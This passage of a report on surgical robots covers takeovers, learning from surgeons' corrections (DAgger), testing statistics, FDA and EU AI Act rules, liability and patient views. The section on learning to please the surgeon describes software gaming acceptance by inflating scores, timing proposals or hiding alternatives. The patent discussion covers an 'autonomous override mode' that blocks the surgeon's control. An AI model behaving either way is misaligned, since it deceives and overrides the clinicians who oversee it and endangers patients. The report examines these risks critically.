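Sometimes the surgeon can't solve the problem through the console and has to convert to open surgery. The team has to detach the robot before operating through a larger incision. If a vessel is bleeding, one instrument should keep pressing on it while the assistant removes the others, leaving the camera until last. The surgeon puts on a sterile gown and gloves, the scrub nurse opens the instruments for open surgery, and the anaesthetist prepares for blood loss. If the robot is autonomous, someone has to lock out the software first so that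 none of its arms move while people are working between them.

Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, argue that surgeons need training in recognizing a robot's errors and in taking over, and that teams need protocols for switching to manual or open surgery. This is expert opinion, but the need is plain, because the operations a robot stops partway through will often be the difficult ones. O'Keeffe notes that researchers have tested surgical AI least on inflamed and scarred gallbladders, where most bile duct injuries occur. A surgeon who takes over in such a case has to finish a hard operation, perhaps after months in which the robot did most of the easy ones.

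A hospital can rehearse all this on a phantom by having the robot stop without warning while it holds a vessel. The team can also time each stage, from the alarm to the first movement by hand and from the decision to convert to the first incision, and replace the assumed 2 seconds with measured figures.

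## What the robot learns from accepted, rejected and altered steps

Engineers can use every takeover and every answer to a proposal as training data to correct mistakes that the original recordings didn't cover. But surgeons answer within seconds and for many reasons, so their answers can be a poor guide to whether a step was right. The studies of learning from corrections described here used computer games, household robots and surgical robots working outside patients. None retrained a robot on answers that surgeons gave while operating on people.

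If the robot proposes placing a clip on the gallbladder's duct and the surgeon accepts, that is weak evidence that the step was right. The surgeon may have checked it carefully, thought it good enough, or pressed the pedal out of habit.

A rejection is evidence that something was wrong with the proposed step, but it doesn't show what. The gallbladder model of Boels and colleagues scores 100 possible actions, so ruling out one leaves 99.

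An alteration is more useful than an acceptance or a rejection because it supplies a better action for the same scene. If the surgeon moves the clip 3 mm along the duct, the software can learn the new position and that the surgeon preferred it to the one the robot proposed. A takeover also supplies an action, but the surgeon may spend the first part of it undoing what the robot did.

### The override record

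To learn from these answers, engineers need to record more than which pedal the surgeon pressed.

| Entry | Why engineers need it |
|---|---|
| Scene: video and instrument positions before, during and after the step | A reviewer can judge the step independently |
| Proposal, with its exact position | It separates a wrong step from a right step in the wrong place |
| Confidence score and software version | Engineers can check the calibration of each version |
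| Alternatives shown | The surgeon may have overlooked a step that wasn't on the list |
| Answer, with any change | A change supplies the better action |
| Delay before the answer | An acceptance after half a second may be a reflex |
| Reason, if the surgeon gives one | It separates "never" from "not yet" and "I'll do this one" |
| Outcome | It can reveal a mistake that the surgeon accepted |

The 2025 patent application *Integrated AI-Powered Adaptive Robotic Surgery System* claims a log that includes the surgeon's overrides, the outcomes and the model version. In another claim, the software sorts departures from the plan into intentional, unintentional and adaptive ones before using them for training. The sorting depends partly on the surgeon's notes, and a surgeon may be reluctant to admit a slip in them.

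The outcome entry will always have gaps. If the surgeon rejects a clip, nobody finds out what that clip would have done.

### Why flawless demonstrations are not enough

Experts rarely get into trouble, so recordings of their work contain few examples of how to get out of it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) demonstrated this problem with the video game *Super Mario Bros.* The expert, a near-optimal planning program, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The software that copied it sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed stuck there, because the demonstrations didn't include that situation. More demonstrations didn't help, because they contained the same early jumps.

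Errors then accumulate. Suppose a movement consists of 100 small steps, and the robot gets each one wrong with probability 0.001 as long as the scene looks familiar. After one mistake the scene looks unfamiliar, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too. A mistake then spoils about 50 steps on average, so the expected number of wrong steps is roughly 100 × 0.001 × 50 = 5, compared with 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 if the robot could recover at once. For a task of *T* steps with an error rate of ε, the number of errors in the worst case grows in proportion to T²ε instead of Tε, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the errors.

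Ross and colleagues' remedy is *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. An expert performs the task, and engineers train a first model to copy the recordings.
2. The model performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. For each scene that the model reached, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there.
4. Engineers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new model on the whole collection.
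5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 several times and keep the model that does best in testing, which may not be the last one.

In a kart-racing game, a model that learned only from the expert's laps kept falling off the track no matter how many laps the expert drove. A model trained with DAgger had stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each.

DAgger's guarantee that errors grow only in proportion to the length of the task holds only if an expert who takes over after a mistake can get back on course within a few steps. A surgeon can do that after a missed grasp but not after a cut through the wrong duct. If a mistake can't be undone, DAgger's worst case may be no better than that of plain copying.

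### Corrections from someone who can take control

In the original DAgger algorithm, the expert supplies answers but doesn't fully control the robot, so the robot can carry out its mistakes. In a variant called HG-DAgger ("human-gated"), a person watches the robot and takes over when necessary, and engineers train the model on that person's movements. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) points out that this requires someone to watch each robot constantly. Other variants use software to predict when the robot needs help. The 2026 paper's method calls a person when the measured contact force differs from the predicted force, so one person can look after several robots.

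In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025), the person nudges the robot by a handle while the robot's software keeps running, and the model learns the size of the nudge. On a surgical robot, this would be closer to altering a step than to taking over.

Engineers also have to decide which parts of an intervention the robot should copy. For *SurgeCount*, the sponge-counting robot, they discard the failing actions and keep only the operator's correction. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) keeps the whole run, which provides more data but may preserve the robot's mistakes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) drops the first moments of each takeover, when people hesitate or move abruptly. That would make sense in surgery too, since a surgeon who takes over may first have to align the hand controls.

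In *RaC* (2025), the operator first brings the robot back to a familiar situation, then demonstrates the correct action. The run ends there because the robot might never reach later situations without the operator's help.

In most of these methods, the person steps in after the robot has started to go wrong. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, tested a method closer to a surgical robot proposing its next step. The operator wears a headset that draws the next 1.5 seconds of the gripper's planned path in the room, and takes control if the path looks wrong. Meanwhile, the robot keeps making predictions, and the software pairs each rejected one with the operator's movement from the same moment and trains the model to prefer the operator's movement.

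The table gives success rates averaged over four household tasks, such as folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer, with 25 trials per task.

| When the operator made the corrections | Model copies the corrections | Model learns to prefer them to its own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| While watching the robot, without a preview | 37% | 31% |
| From the preview, before an expected error | 40% | 54% |
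| A mixture of both | 52% | 12% |

Learning from pairs worked best with previewed corrections, but it did worst of all with the mixture. A surgical robot's log would contain the same mixture, because clinicians would reject or alter some steps before the robot moves and take over others during the movement. Engineers should therefore test each kind of correction separately before combining them. Each result in the table comes from only five runs with corrections per task, so the exact figures may not hold even for similar tasks.

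Consent mode suits this kind of learning because the surgeon can supply a better step before anything moves. But if people always stop the robot in time, it gets little practice recovering from errors. Kim and colleagues addressed this by including staged failures in SRT-H's training, and they used DAgger to fine-tune the model that plans in words. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, the robot learns from spoken corrections, but people gave it none during its published tests.

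*SimRetract* (2026) tested the effect of recovery demonstrations on a robot that takes over a retractor, the tool that holds tissue out of the way, from a person. In 50 attempts with a real robot, it kept the tissue in place through the handover 34% of the time without recovery training and 78% with it. But recovery demonstrations didn't make up for less varied training data. A model trained with them on half as much data, which covered fewer grasp positions, succeeded only 18% of the time.

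### How often the labels are wrong

DAgger assumes that the expert's answers are right. Suppose engineers label every accepted proposal "right" and every rejected one "wrong", and surgeons answer as they did in the experiment with mock overlays. If 10 proposals in 100 are wrong, the labels come out like this:

| Label | Proposals | Share actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Right" (accepted) | 75 | 8% |
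| "Wrong" (rejected) | 25 | 16% |

The second figure follows from the share of wrong proposals (*w* = 0.10), the share of those that surgeons catch (*c* = 0.394) and the share of correct proposals that they refuse (*f* = 0.231):

w × c / (w × c + (1 − w) × f) = 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.208) ≈ 16%

So about five out of six "wrong" labels would train the robot to avoid a correct step. Of the 100 labels, 73 are correct, compared with 90 if engineers labelled every proposal "right" without asking anyone.

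A rejection raises the chance that the proposal was wrong from 10% to 16%, which justifies reviewing the case but not retraining the robot on it.

Each additional opinion of the same kind adds only a little information. If five surgeons with these rates independently rejected a proposal, there would still be a 38% chance that it was correct. Real surgeons would make some of the same errors, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than this.

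Expert reviewers have better information because they can replay the video and see what later dissection uncovered. They should give their own judgement before they see the surgeon's answer. If they review only the 25 rejections, they can find at most 4 of the 10 wrong proposals, because the surgeon accepted the other 6. Reviewing all 100 proposals, which come from about six operations of 17 steps each, would take an hour and 40 minutes at one minute per proposal. A hospital could save time by reviewing only the rejections, a random sample of acceptances, and every step of any operation that led to a complication.

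Outcomes are a useful check on both the surgeon and the reviewer, but they arrive late and don't identify which step was responsible. A bile leak that appears days later could come from any of several clips. Many wrong steps also do no visible harm, sometimes because the surgeon compensates. If a surgeon shifts the tissue so that a badly aimed clip lands well, the record shows an accepted step with a good outcome.

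### One surgeon's habits

Some rejections have nothing to do with safety. A surgeon who always clips the artery first will reject every proposal to start with the duct. If that surgeon performs half the operations in the training data, the robot may learn the habit as a general rule and propose clipping the artery first to colleagues who start with the duct.

Colan and colleagues conclude in their review of robotic assistants that these systems need to adapt to each surgeon's preferences while keeping to procedural standards. They also cite a finding that less experienced surgeons benefited more from autonomous systems and rated them easier to use. Trainees may therefore accept more proposals than experts, and pooling the two groups' responses would hide the difference.

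Engineers could store each surgeon's preferences, such as the order of clips or the camera angle, in a profile. The profile shouldn't affect which steps need consent, because otherwise a surgeon who rarely objects would get fewer chances to object.

### Learning to please the surgeon

If engineers reward a system for accepted proposals, it may learn to propose whatever surgeons readily accept. Suppose that at one point in an operation, clipping immediately is right 80% of the time, and surgeons accept it 90% of the time because it moves the operation along. Freeing more tissue first is right 95% of the time, but surgeons accept it only 70% of the time. Rewarding acceptance would favour clipping, even though it is right less often.

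If the software also controls the display, it could raise the acceptance rate in other ways, such as showing higher scores, making proposals when the surgeon is busy, or leaving a strong alternative off the list. This can happen without any engineer intending it, because training reinforces whatever behavior is rewarded, and an acceptance is rewarded equally whether the surgeon was careful or tired.

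Surgeons may make fewer corrections simply because they have stopped checking the robot's proposals, so success must be measured separately. *RoboPrompt* (2026) measured both for a robot that put bread in a toaster, hung up a cup and pushed a ball. After each round of DAgger, the robot succeeded more often and people had to steer it less. For a surgical robot, engineers should base the reward on reviewed cases and should not let the system learn to change the timing or layout of its proposals.

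### A patent claim on recurring feedback

The 2025 application also claims a way to learn from surgeons' feedback. The software rewards or penalizes parts of the AI system, then updates "decision weights and override likelihood in subsequent procedures based on recurring feedback patterns." An application doesn't have to include test results, so the claim alone doesn't show that the method works.

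Waiting for feedback to recur before learning from it is sensible because it filters out a slip of the foot or one odd case, but it doesn't filter out habits or shared mistakes, which also recur. If most surgeons accept a clip placed slightly too close to the common bile duct, their acceptance will look like strong support for that placement.

"Override likelihood" could mean the chance that the surgeon will overrule the software, and a robot could use a high value as a reason to ask first. It could also mean the chance that the software will overrule the surgeon. Another claim in the application describes an "autonomous override mode", in which the software can temporarily limit or block the surgeon's manual control after detecting a high-risk departure from the plan or signs that the surgeon is tired. Under the second meaning, the software might be quicker to restrict a surgeon whose past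 choices often differed from its own.

Even the first reading is risky if the robot skips the question whenever the value is low. Surgeons who accept out of habit would then be asked less often, so they would make fewer of the rejections that could correct the estimate. A safer rule would let feedback add questions automatically but require engineers to review any change that removes them.

### Learning during use or in tested batches

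A robot that learned during use could change its model after each answer, perhaps in the middle of an operation. This might keep it from repeating a mistake on the next patient, but a wrong label would take effect at once, before anyone had tested the result. Two robots that were identical when they left the factory would gradually behave differently, and a surgeon who used both couldn't rely on experience with one to predict the other.

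Engineers would also have to recheck the confidence scores and the threshold after every change, which they couldn't do during an operation.

Thompson and colleagues regard the inability to learn online in the real world as a major obstacle for surgical robots, but they expect that human interventions could help them improve. Batch retraining is one way to use those interventions. Jiang and colleagues keep the model fixed while they collect corrections, then retrain it. *Pixel-UMI* trains a new model from scratch after each round. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) restarts from the same original model each time and mixes new corrections with older data, which helps prevent the model from losing skills.

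Engineers would review the labels, retrain the model and test it on cases the old version handled well and cases it got wrong. They would then recalibrate the scores and run the new version during real operations without showing its predictions to the surgeon. Regulators may also have to approve the change. If the new version does worse on any important kind of case, the hospital keeps the old one.

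Updating the model in batches delays corrections. If a fault affects one operation in 200, and the hospitals that share the software perform 400 operations a month, the fault could appear six times in the three months between releases. Engineers can prevent this by adding a simple rule that withdraws the faulty proposal, leaving surgeons to do that step by hand until the next release.

The robot can also store a correction during an operation without retraining. If the surgeon marks a tube as the common bile duct, the software should record that as a fact about this patient, avoid proposing a clip there, and delete the mark when the operation ends.

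## Testing, regulation and responsibility

Engineers have to test every retrained version of the robot before surgeons use it on patients. Testing the software alone isn't enough, because the patient's safety also depends on how surgeons respond to the robot's proposals. Good average accuracy can hide problems with those responses. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study in which Wang and colleagues had 40 clinicians evaluate 200 knee ligament cases with and without AI support. Accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors, or about 1.6% of all judgements.

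A fair test runs the same cases with the surgeon alone, the robot alone and the two together. If the robot alone does better than the pair, the surgeon's review is doing more harm than good, and if the surgeon alone does better than the pair, the hospital doesn't need the robot.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted | Share of all wrong proposals that the surgeon lets run | A surgeon who refuses everything gets a perfect result |
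| False rejections | Share of all correct proposals that the surgeon refuses | A surgeon who accepts everything gets a perfect result |
| Takeover time | Seconds from the start of the error to the first controlled movement by hand | A fast takeover can still tear tissue |
| Harm after takeover | Damage to tissue, as judged by reviewers who don't know which interface the surgeon used | A small test will rarely include the worst injuries |
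| Workload | A questionnaire such as NASA-TLX, plus performance on a second task | A low workload may mean that the surgeon has stopped checking |
| Performance with the robot off | The same surgeon's results by hand, before using the robot and months later | Other operations by hand in between can hide a loss of skill |

Averages are a poor summary of takeover times. If 95 takeovers take 2 seconds and five take 12, the average is 2.5 seconds, but the five slow ones are the most likely to injure someone. Researchers should also report the slowest times.

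Researchers should also decide before the test how to weigh accepting a wrong proposal against rejecting a correct one. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. With interface A, surgeons accept 40% of the wrong proposals and reject 5% of the correct ones. With interface B, both figures are 20%. B prevents two more wrong steps but causes about 149 more false rejections, so it is better only if a wrong step is more than about 74 times as bad as a false rejection. That is plausible for cutting a duct but not for moving the camera. If researchers choose the ratio after seeing the results, they can make either interface appear better.

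*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* treats *recoverability* as the key safety measure for systems that recommend or carry out actions. Recoverability is the person's ability to recognize a failure, interrupt the system and rescue the patient before the damage becomes permanent. No single row of the table measures it, so a team has to follow each planted error from the first wrong proposal to the final state of the tissue.

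### From the simulator to patients

The programme below is based on the kinds of evidence each setting can provide. It isn't an official requirement, and none of the robots described so far has completed it.

| Stage | What it adds | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator and recorded operations | Many surgeons and rare anatomy, at low cost | Yes, in large numbers |
| Phantoms and tissue outside the body | Real instruments, grip and handover | Yes |
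| Live animals under anaesthesia | Bleeding and breathing | A few, if an animal ethics committee agrees |
| Patients, with the proposals hidden | How often the software is wrong in real operations | No |
| Patients, with a second surgeon supervising | Real decisions under real pressure | No |
| Routine use | Rare injuries, and changes over time | No; surgeons return to the simulator for these |

In the fourth stage, the surgeon operates as usual while the software records what it would have proposed. Its mistakes can't affect the patient, and reviewers can count them afterwards. But because the surgeon never sees the proposals, reviewers can't tell from this stage how many wrong ones the surgeon would catch.

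The fifth stage should begin in consent mode, with steps that the team can undo. The second surgeon needs a separate stop control. Having a second surgeon who can stop the robot protects the patient but also makes the results look better than they would with one surgeon, so researchers should record which surgeon noticed each problem.

Trials in patients can't replace tests with planted errors, because natural errors are too rare. At the earlier example's rate of one wrong proposal in about 59 operations, collecting 300 wrong proposals would take more than 17,000 operations. Completing 100 operations without a bile duct injury doesn't prove much either, because that result is compatible with a true injury rate of up to 3%, while major bile duct injuries occur in well under 1% of patients in ordinary gallbladder surgery.

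### What 300 planted errors can prove

Suppose surgeons face 300 planted errors in a simulator and catch every one. If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or just under 1%

Surgeons who miss 1% of the robot's errors would get through 300 trials without a miss only 4.9% of the time, so 300 trials with no misses support the claim, at 95% confidence, that surgeons miss less than 1% of errors. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the miss rate. If the surgeons miss one error, the team needs 473 trials to support the same claim, and 628 if they miss two. The team has to choose the number of trials in advance, because adding trials until the result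 looks good makes the test easier to pass.

Surgeons are far from this standard. In the experiment with mock overlays, they accepted about three in five wrong suggestions, so a similar group would probably miss one of the first few planted errors. For now, comparing interface designs would be more useful. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in wrong acceptances from 60% to 40%, researchers need about 97 independent judgements for each interface.

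Both calculations assume that trials are independent, but repeated trials by the same surgeons aren't. If one surgeon in ten always misses a certain error and the other nine never do, the true miss rate is 10%. A group of 15 surgeons would still have a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of including none who miss it. If each of them faced the error 20 times, the team would then record 300 successes in 300 trials and claim a miss rate below 1%. With 300 different surgeons, such a result would be practically impossible.

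Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of trials per surgeon, and *ρ* measures how alike one surgeon's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different surgeons) to 1 (always the same). With 20 trials each and an assumed *ρ* of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. The 300 trials then carry about as much information as 62 independent ones, and a perfect result supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 4.7%. To match 300 independent trials, the team would need 72 surgeons doing 20 trials each. The team also has to take *ρ* from earlier studies, because a test with no misses can't show how misses cluster.

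The errors in a test can also be mostly of one type. Testing three hundred versions of a clip on the wrong duct supports claims only about that mistake and not about others, such as a torn artery.

People catch more failures when failures are common, so a test with many planted errors overstates how well surgeons will catch errors in practice. A test could instead have 300 surgeons each judge 50 proposals, only one of which is wrong. This would take each surgeon a little over eight minutes at 10 seconds per proposal. But 300 surgeons would be hard to recruit, and eight minutes can't reproduce the effect of working for six months with a robot that is nearly always right.

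### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, the most relevant documents concern *human factors*, the study of how people use equipment and where they make mistakes with it. On 29 May 2026, the FDA (2026) announced final guidance that sets out a risk-based framework for what human factors information makers should submit when they apply to sell a device. The agency had requested this information for years, but Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, explains that makers couldn't always tell which devices needed testing with users. This was especially true of the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The consulting firm Exponent (2026) notes that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding what to submit, and that the FDA's electronic application templates include a section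 on human factors validation from 1 August.

In a validation test, people like the intended users carry out the critical tasks on the finished device, and observers record their mistakes and ask what caused them. A critical task is one in which a mistake could cause serious harm, so responding to a robot's proposal to clip or cut should qualify. The FDA describes the general process in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). The 2016 edition recommended testing at least 15 people from each user group. That is often enough to expose a confusing button, but if each person is shown one planted error and all 15 catch it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18%.

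These documents are recommendations. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". The binding duties are more general. A maker of a surgical robot must get FDA clearance or approval before selling it, and must validate the design under the agency's quality rules. A maker that departs from the guidance has to persuade the FDA by other means that surgeons can use the device safely.

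Another FDA guidance document from 2026 covers software that advises clinicians but isn't legally a medical device. It doesn't cover a robot that analyses live video and moves instruments, because that is a medical device, but one of its principles would suit these robots. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* summarizes the principle as saying that clinicians should be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the recommendation.

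### Approving software that changes

A robot that learns from overrides will come to differ from the version the FDA reviewed. The agency addresses this with the *predetermined change control plan*, which it explains in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will validate them, and assesses their effects. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Changes outside the plan may still require a new application.

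For the gallbladder robot, a plan might cover retraining the software on more videos, provided the retrained software recognizes difficult anatomy at least as well as before. Adding cutting to a robot cleared only for placing clips would go well beyond the plan. Switching from consent mode to veto mode probably would too, even if the software's predictions stayed the same, because it changes what the surgeon has to do.

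The plan should include a new test with surgeons, because surgeons and software together can perform worse even when the software improves. Suppose an update cuts the share of wrong proposals from 1% to 0.5%. If surgeons then relax and miss 90% of the wrong proposals instead of 40%, those that get through rise from 0.40% to 0.45% of all proposals, an increase that a test of the software alone would not detect.

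### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law is more explicit about oversight. The AI Act sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and the binding text appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The maker has to supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
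- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article names as automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The display has to make the robot's proposal understandable, and the control for rejecting it has to work. A stop button that freezes an arm while the arm is pulling on an artery may not meet the requirement to stop in a safe state.

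Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), two legal scholars, analyse the Act's explicit mention of automation bias and describe the provider's duty as one of enabling awareness. That duty is weaker than it may appear, because someone can know about automation bias and still accept the wrong clip, as the doctors trained in AI literacy did with wrong diagnoses. A maker might argue that a warning in the manual is enough. The best reply is that the same article of the Act also requires a design that people can oversee *effectively*, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour hardly achieves that.

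When an AI system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The article has no equivalent rule for surgery.

None of these duties applies to surgical robots yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, the later date covers most medical devices that contain AI.

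Systems already on sale by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A robot launched in July 2028 could therefore avoid Article 14 for years, and its maker would have a reason to keep each update small. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which may affect public hospitals.

It is also unclear which robots will count as high-risk. An AI system can qualify as a regulated product in its own right or as a *safety component* of one. According to the introduction to the 2026 regulation, software meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience has no safety function. A manufacturer might describe next-step prediction in those terms, but a regulator could reply that software that chooses where to cut is part of what the medical device does.

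### Device rules and technical standards

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is already binding and will be the main regulation covering these interfaces until 2028. It requires makers to reduce the risk of user error as far as possible, taking account of users' training and the conditions in which they work, and to support their safety claims with clinical evidence. An independent body must assess riskier devices before they are sold.

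The trade association MedTech Europe reports that the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, prevailed in 2026 with its position that makers should meet the requirements of the device rules and the AI Act in parallel. A specialist from the testing company TÜV SÜD told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that a separate proposal to revise the device rules would give them precedence over the AI Act. According to a Council report, the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, so the final text is some way off.

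Under the international usability standard IEC 62366-1, makers identify the mistakes that could cause harm, improve the interface through early tests, and evaluate the final version with users. Another international standard, IEC 80601-2-77, covers the basic safety and essential performance of robotic surgical equipment. It dates from 2019, before SRT-H and similar robots. Standards are voluntary in principle, although regulators often accept compliance as evidence.

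| Text | Legal force | Main relevance to an override interface |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on human factors | Recommendation | Tests with users on tasks that could cause serious harm |
| FDA guidance on change plans | Recommendation | Advance description and testing of software changes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, from August 2028 for most medical devices | Understanding, override, safe stop, awareness of automation bias |
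| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding now | Reduction of risks from users' mistakes |
| IEC 62366-1 | Voluntary | Process for finding and testing hazardous mistakes |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Voluntary | Safety of the robotic equipment |

None of these texts requires surgeons to catch a stated share of wrong proposals. The AI Act requires makers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they define beforehand. A maker could include the share of wrong proposals that surgeons miss, or it could measure only the software. A robot with a working reject button could therefore satisfy much of what regulators ask even if surgeons rarely pressed it when they should.

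### Is the surgeon who can override answerable?

The usual view is that the surgeon is responsible for the outcome. Cho and colleagues say that surgeons retain full legal and ethical responsibility, however much the robot does.

There is a good case for holding the surgeon responsible for a step the robot proposed. The surgeon knows the patient's history, sees the tissue and can refuse the step. The patient agreed to be in that surgeon's care. If "the robot proposed it" were an adequate defence, the person best placed to prevent an injury would have less reason to look for one, and the patient would have to pursue a software company to get an answer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* lists duties that surgeons can't hand over, including judging whether a recommendation fits the patient, recognizing unsafe advice and rescuing the patient when something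 fails. Duffourc and colleagues held focus groups with 18 surgeons from the European Union and the United States, who accepted that they would remain responsible when using AI.

The opposing argument is that surgeons should be held responsible for not overriding the robot only if they could realistically have done so. They need information, time, a control that works and the skill to finish by hand. In the study of recorded bowel operations, few unaided surgeons reacted during a ureteral injury, and a 3-second countdown would leave them even less time. The maker chose the countdown, the confidence threshold and the picture on the screen. Holding the surgeon solely responsible makes them what the cardiothoracic review calls a "liability sink" for failures outside their control. It also gives the company less reason to design a system that makes errors visible, because it can always say the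 surgeon should have rejected the step.

The public tends to blame the clinician, but not the clinician alone. The same review reports a survey by Khullar and colleagues on who is liable when a medical error involves AI. Respondents could name more than one party.

| Party held liable | Public | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician | 66.0% | 57.3% |
| The company that sold the AI | 32.9% | 43.8% |
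| The healthcare organization | 22.6% | 29.2% |

The review divides responsibility along similar lines. Surgeons answer for their clinical judgement, makers for design, validation, warnings and updates, and hospitals for training, local checks and tracking software versions. This division is sensible, but it doesn't settle who is to blame when all three fall short. In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, a surgeon's opinion piece, Jacobs (2026) regards the division of blame as unresolved and urges the profession to settle it before a patient is harmed. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* warns that teams may also be confused during an operation about who is in charge when a decision comes from an AI model.

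Test results could help decide individual cases. If half of all trained surgeons miss a certain error on a certain interface, it is hard to call one surgeon careless for missing it, though the charge is more reasonable if 98% catch it. Responsibility also depends on the mode. A surgeon who studied a clearly marked clip for ten seconds and accepted it had a real choice, but one who had a second and a half to stop a moving arm may not have. The override record would contain these details, so patients and surgeons need access to it as well as the maker.

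Those who hold the surgeon responsible can fairly reply that a surgeon who knows people can't supervise a robot reliably can decline to use it. But then the decisive choice comes before the operation, and the hospital that bought the robot and the company that described its safety also had a part in that choice.

A surgeon can also be blamed for overriding the system. The cardiothoracic review suggests that repeatedly ignoring a well-validated system without good reason may be as irresponsible as following it blindly, and recommends recording the reasons when the final decision differs materially from the AI's advice. However, recording reasons only for disagreement would favour accepting the advice, as would a control that demands a reason only for rejections.

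The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make claims against manufacturers easier. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. A patient can claim compensation from the maker without proving negligence, but must still show that the product was defective and caused the injury. Courts will have to decide whether an interface is defective if most surgeons using it overlook a wrong clip.

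### What patients said

Patients want a surgeon to make the decisions, even when they are willing to let a robot do some of the work. For *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Overall, 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have surgery with a partly autonomous robot. The figure was 43% if the robot would control the instruments (46% in the paper's abstract) and 14% if it would control decisions that could leave the patient disabled.

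Nearly all the patients wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control over every part of the process, and all expected the surgeon to be in the room. This fits consent mode better than veto mode, at least for irreversible steps, although the interviewers didn't ask about the two modes. Several patients raised problems that engineers also worry about. One feared a glitch that would happen too late for the surgeon to correct. Another wondered whether a surgeon who had relied on the robot until it failed would still know how to finish the operation.

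Before agreeing, almost all the patients (98%) wanted to hear how the robot would be used, 86% asked about the team's experience with robotic surgery, and 74% wanted to know how the surgeon would deal with a robot failure. About three-quarters (76%) wanted to know whether the hospital would collect their data and use it to train the robot. A consent conversation would therefore have to cover the override record as well as the operation. Some patients compared the robot to a trainee, and said they would expect the surgeon to disclose a trainee's part in an operation too.

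The patients were answering questions about an imagined operation. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, and with 50 participants, the margin of error on the 56% is about 14 percentage points. The interviewers had also described several benefits of such robots at the start, which may have made people more willing. Patients also asked for failure and complication rates, which nobody can yet provide for a robot that proposes its next step.
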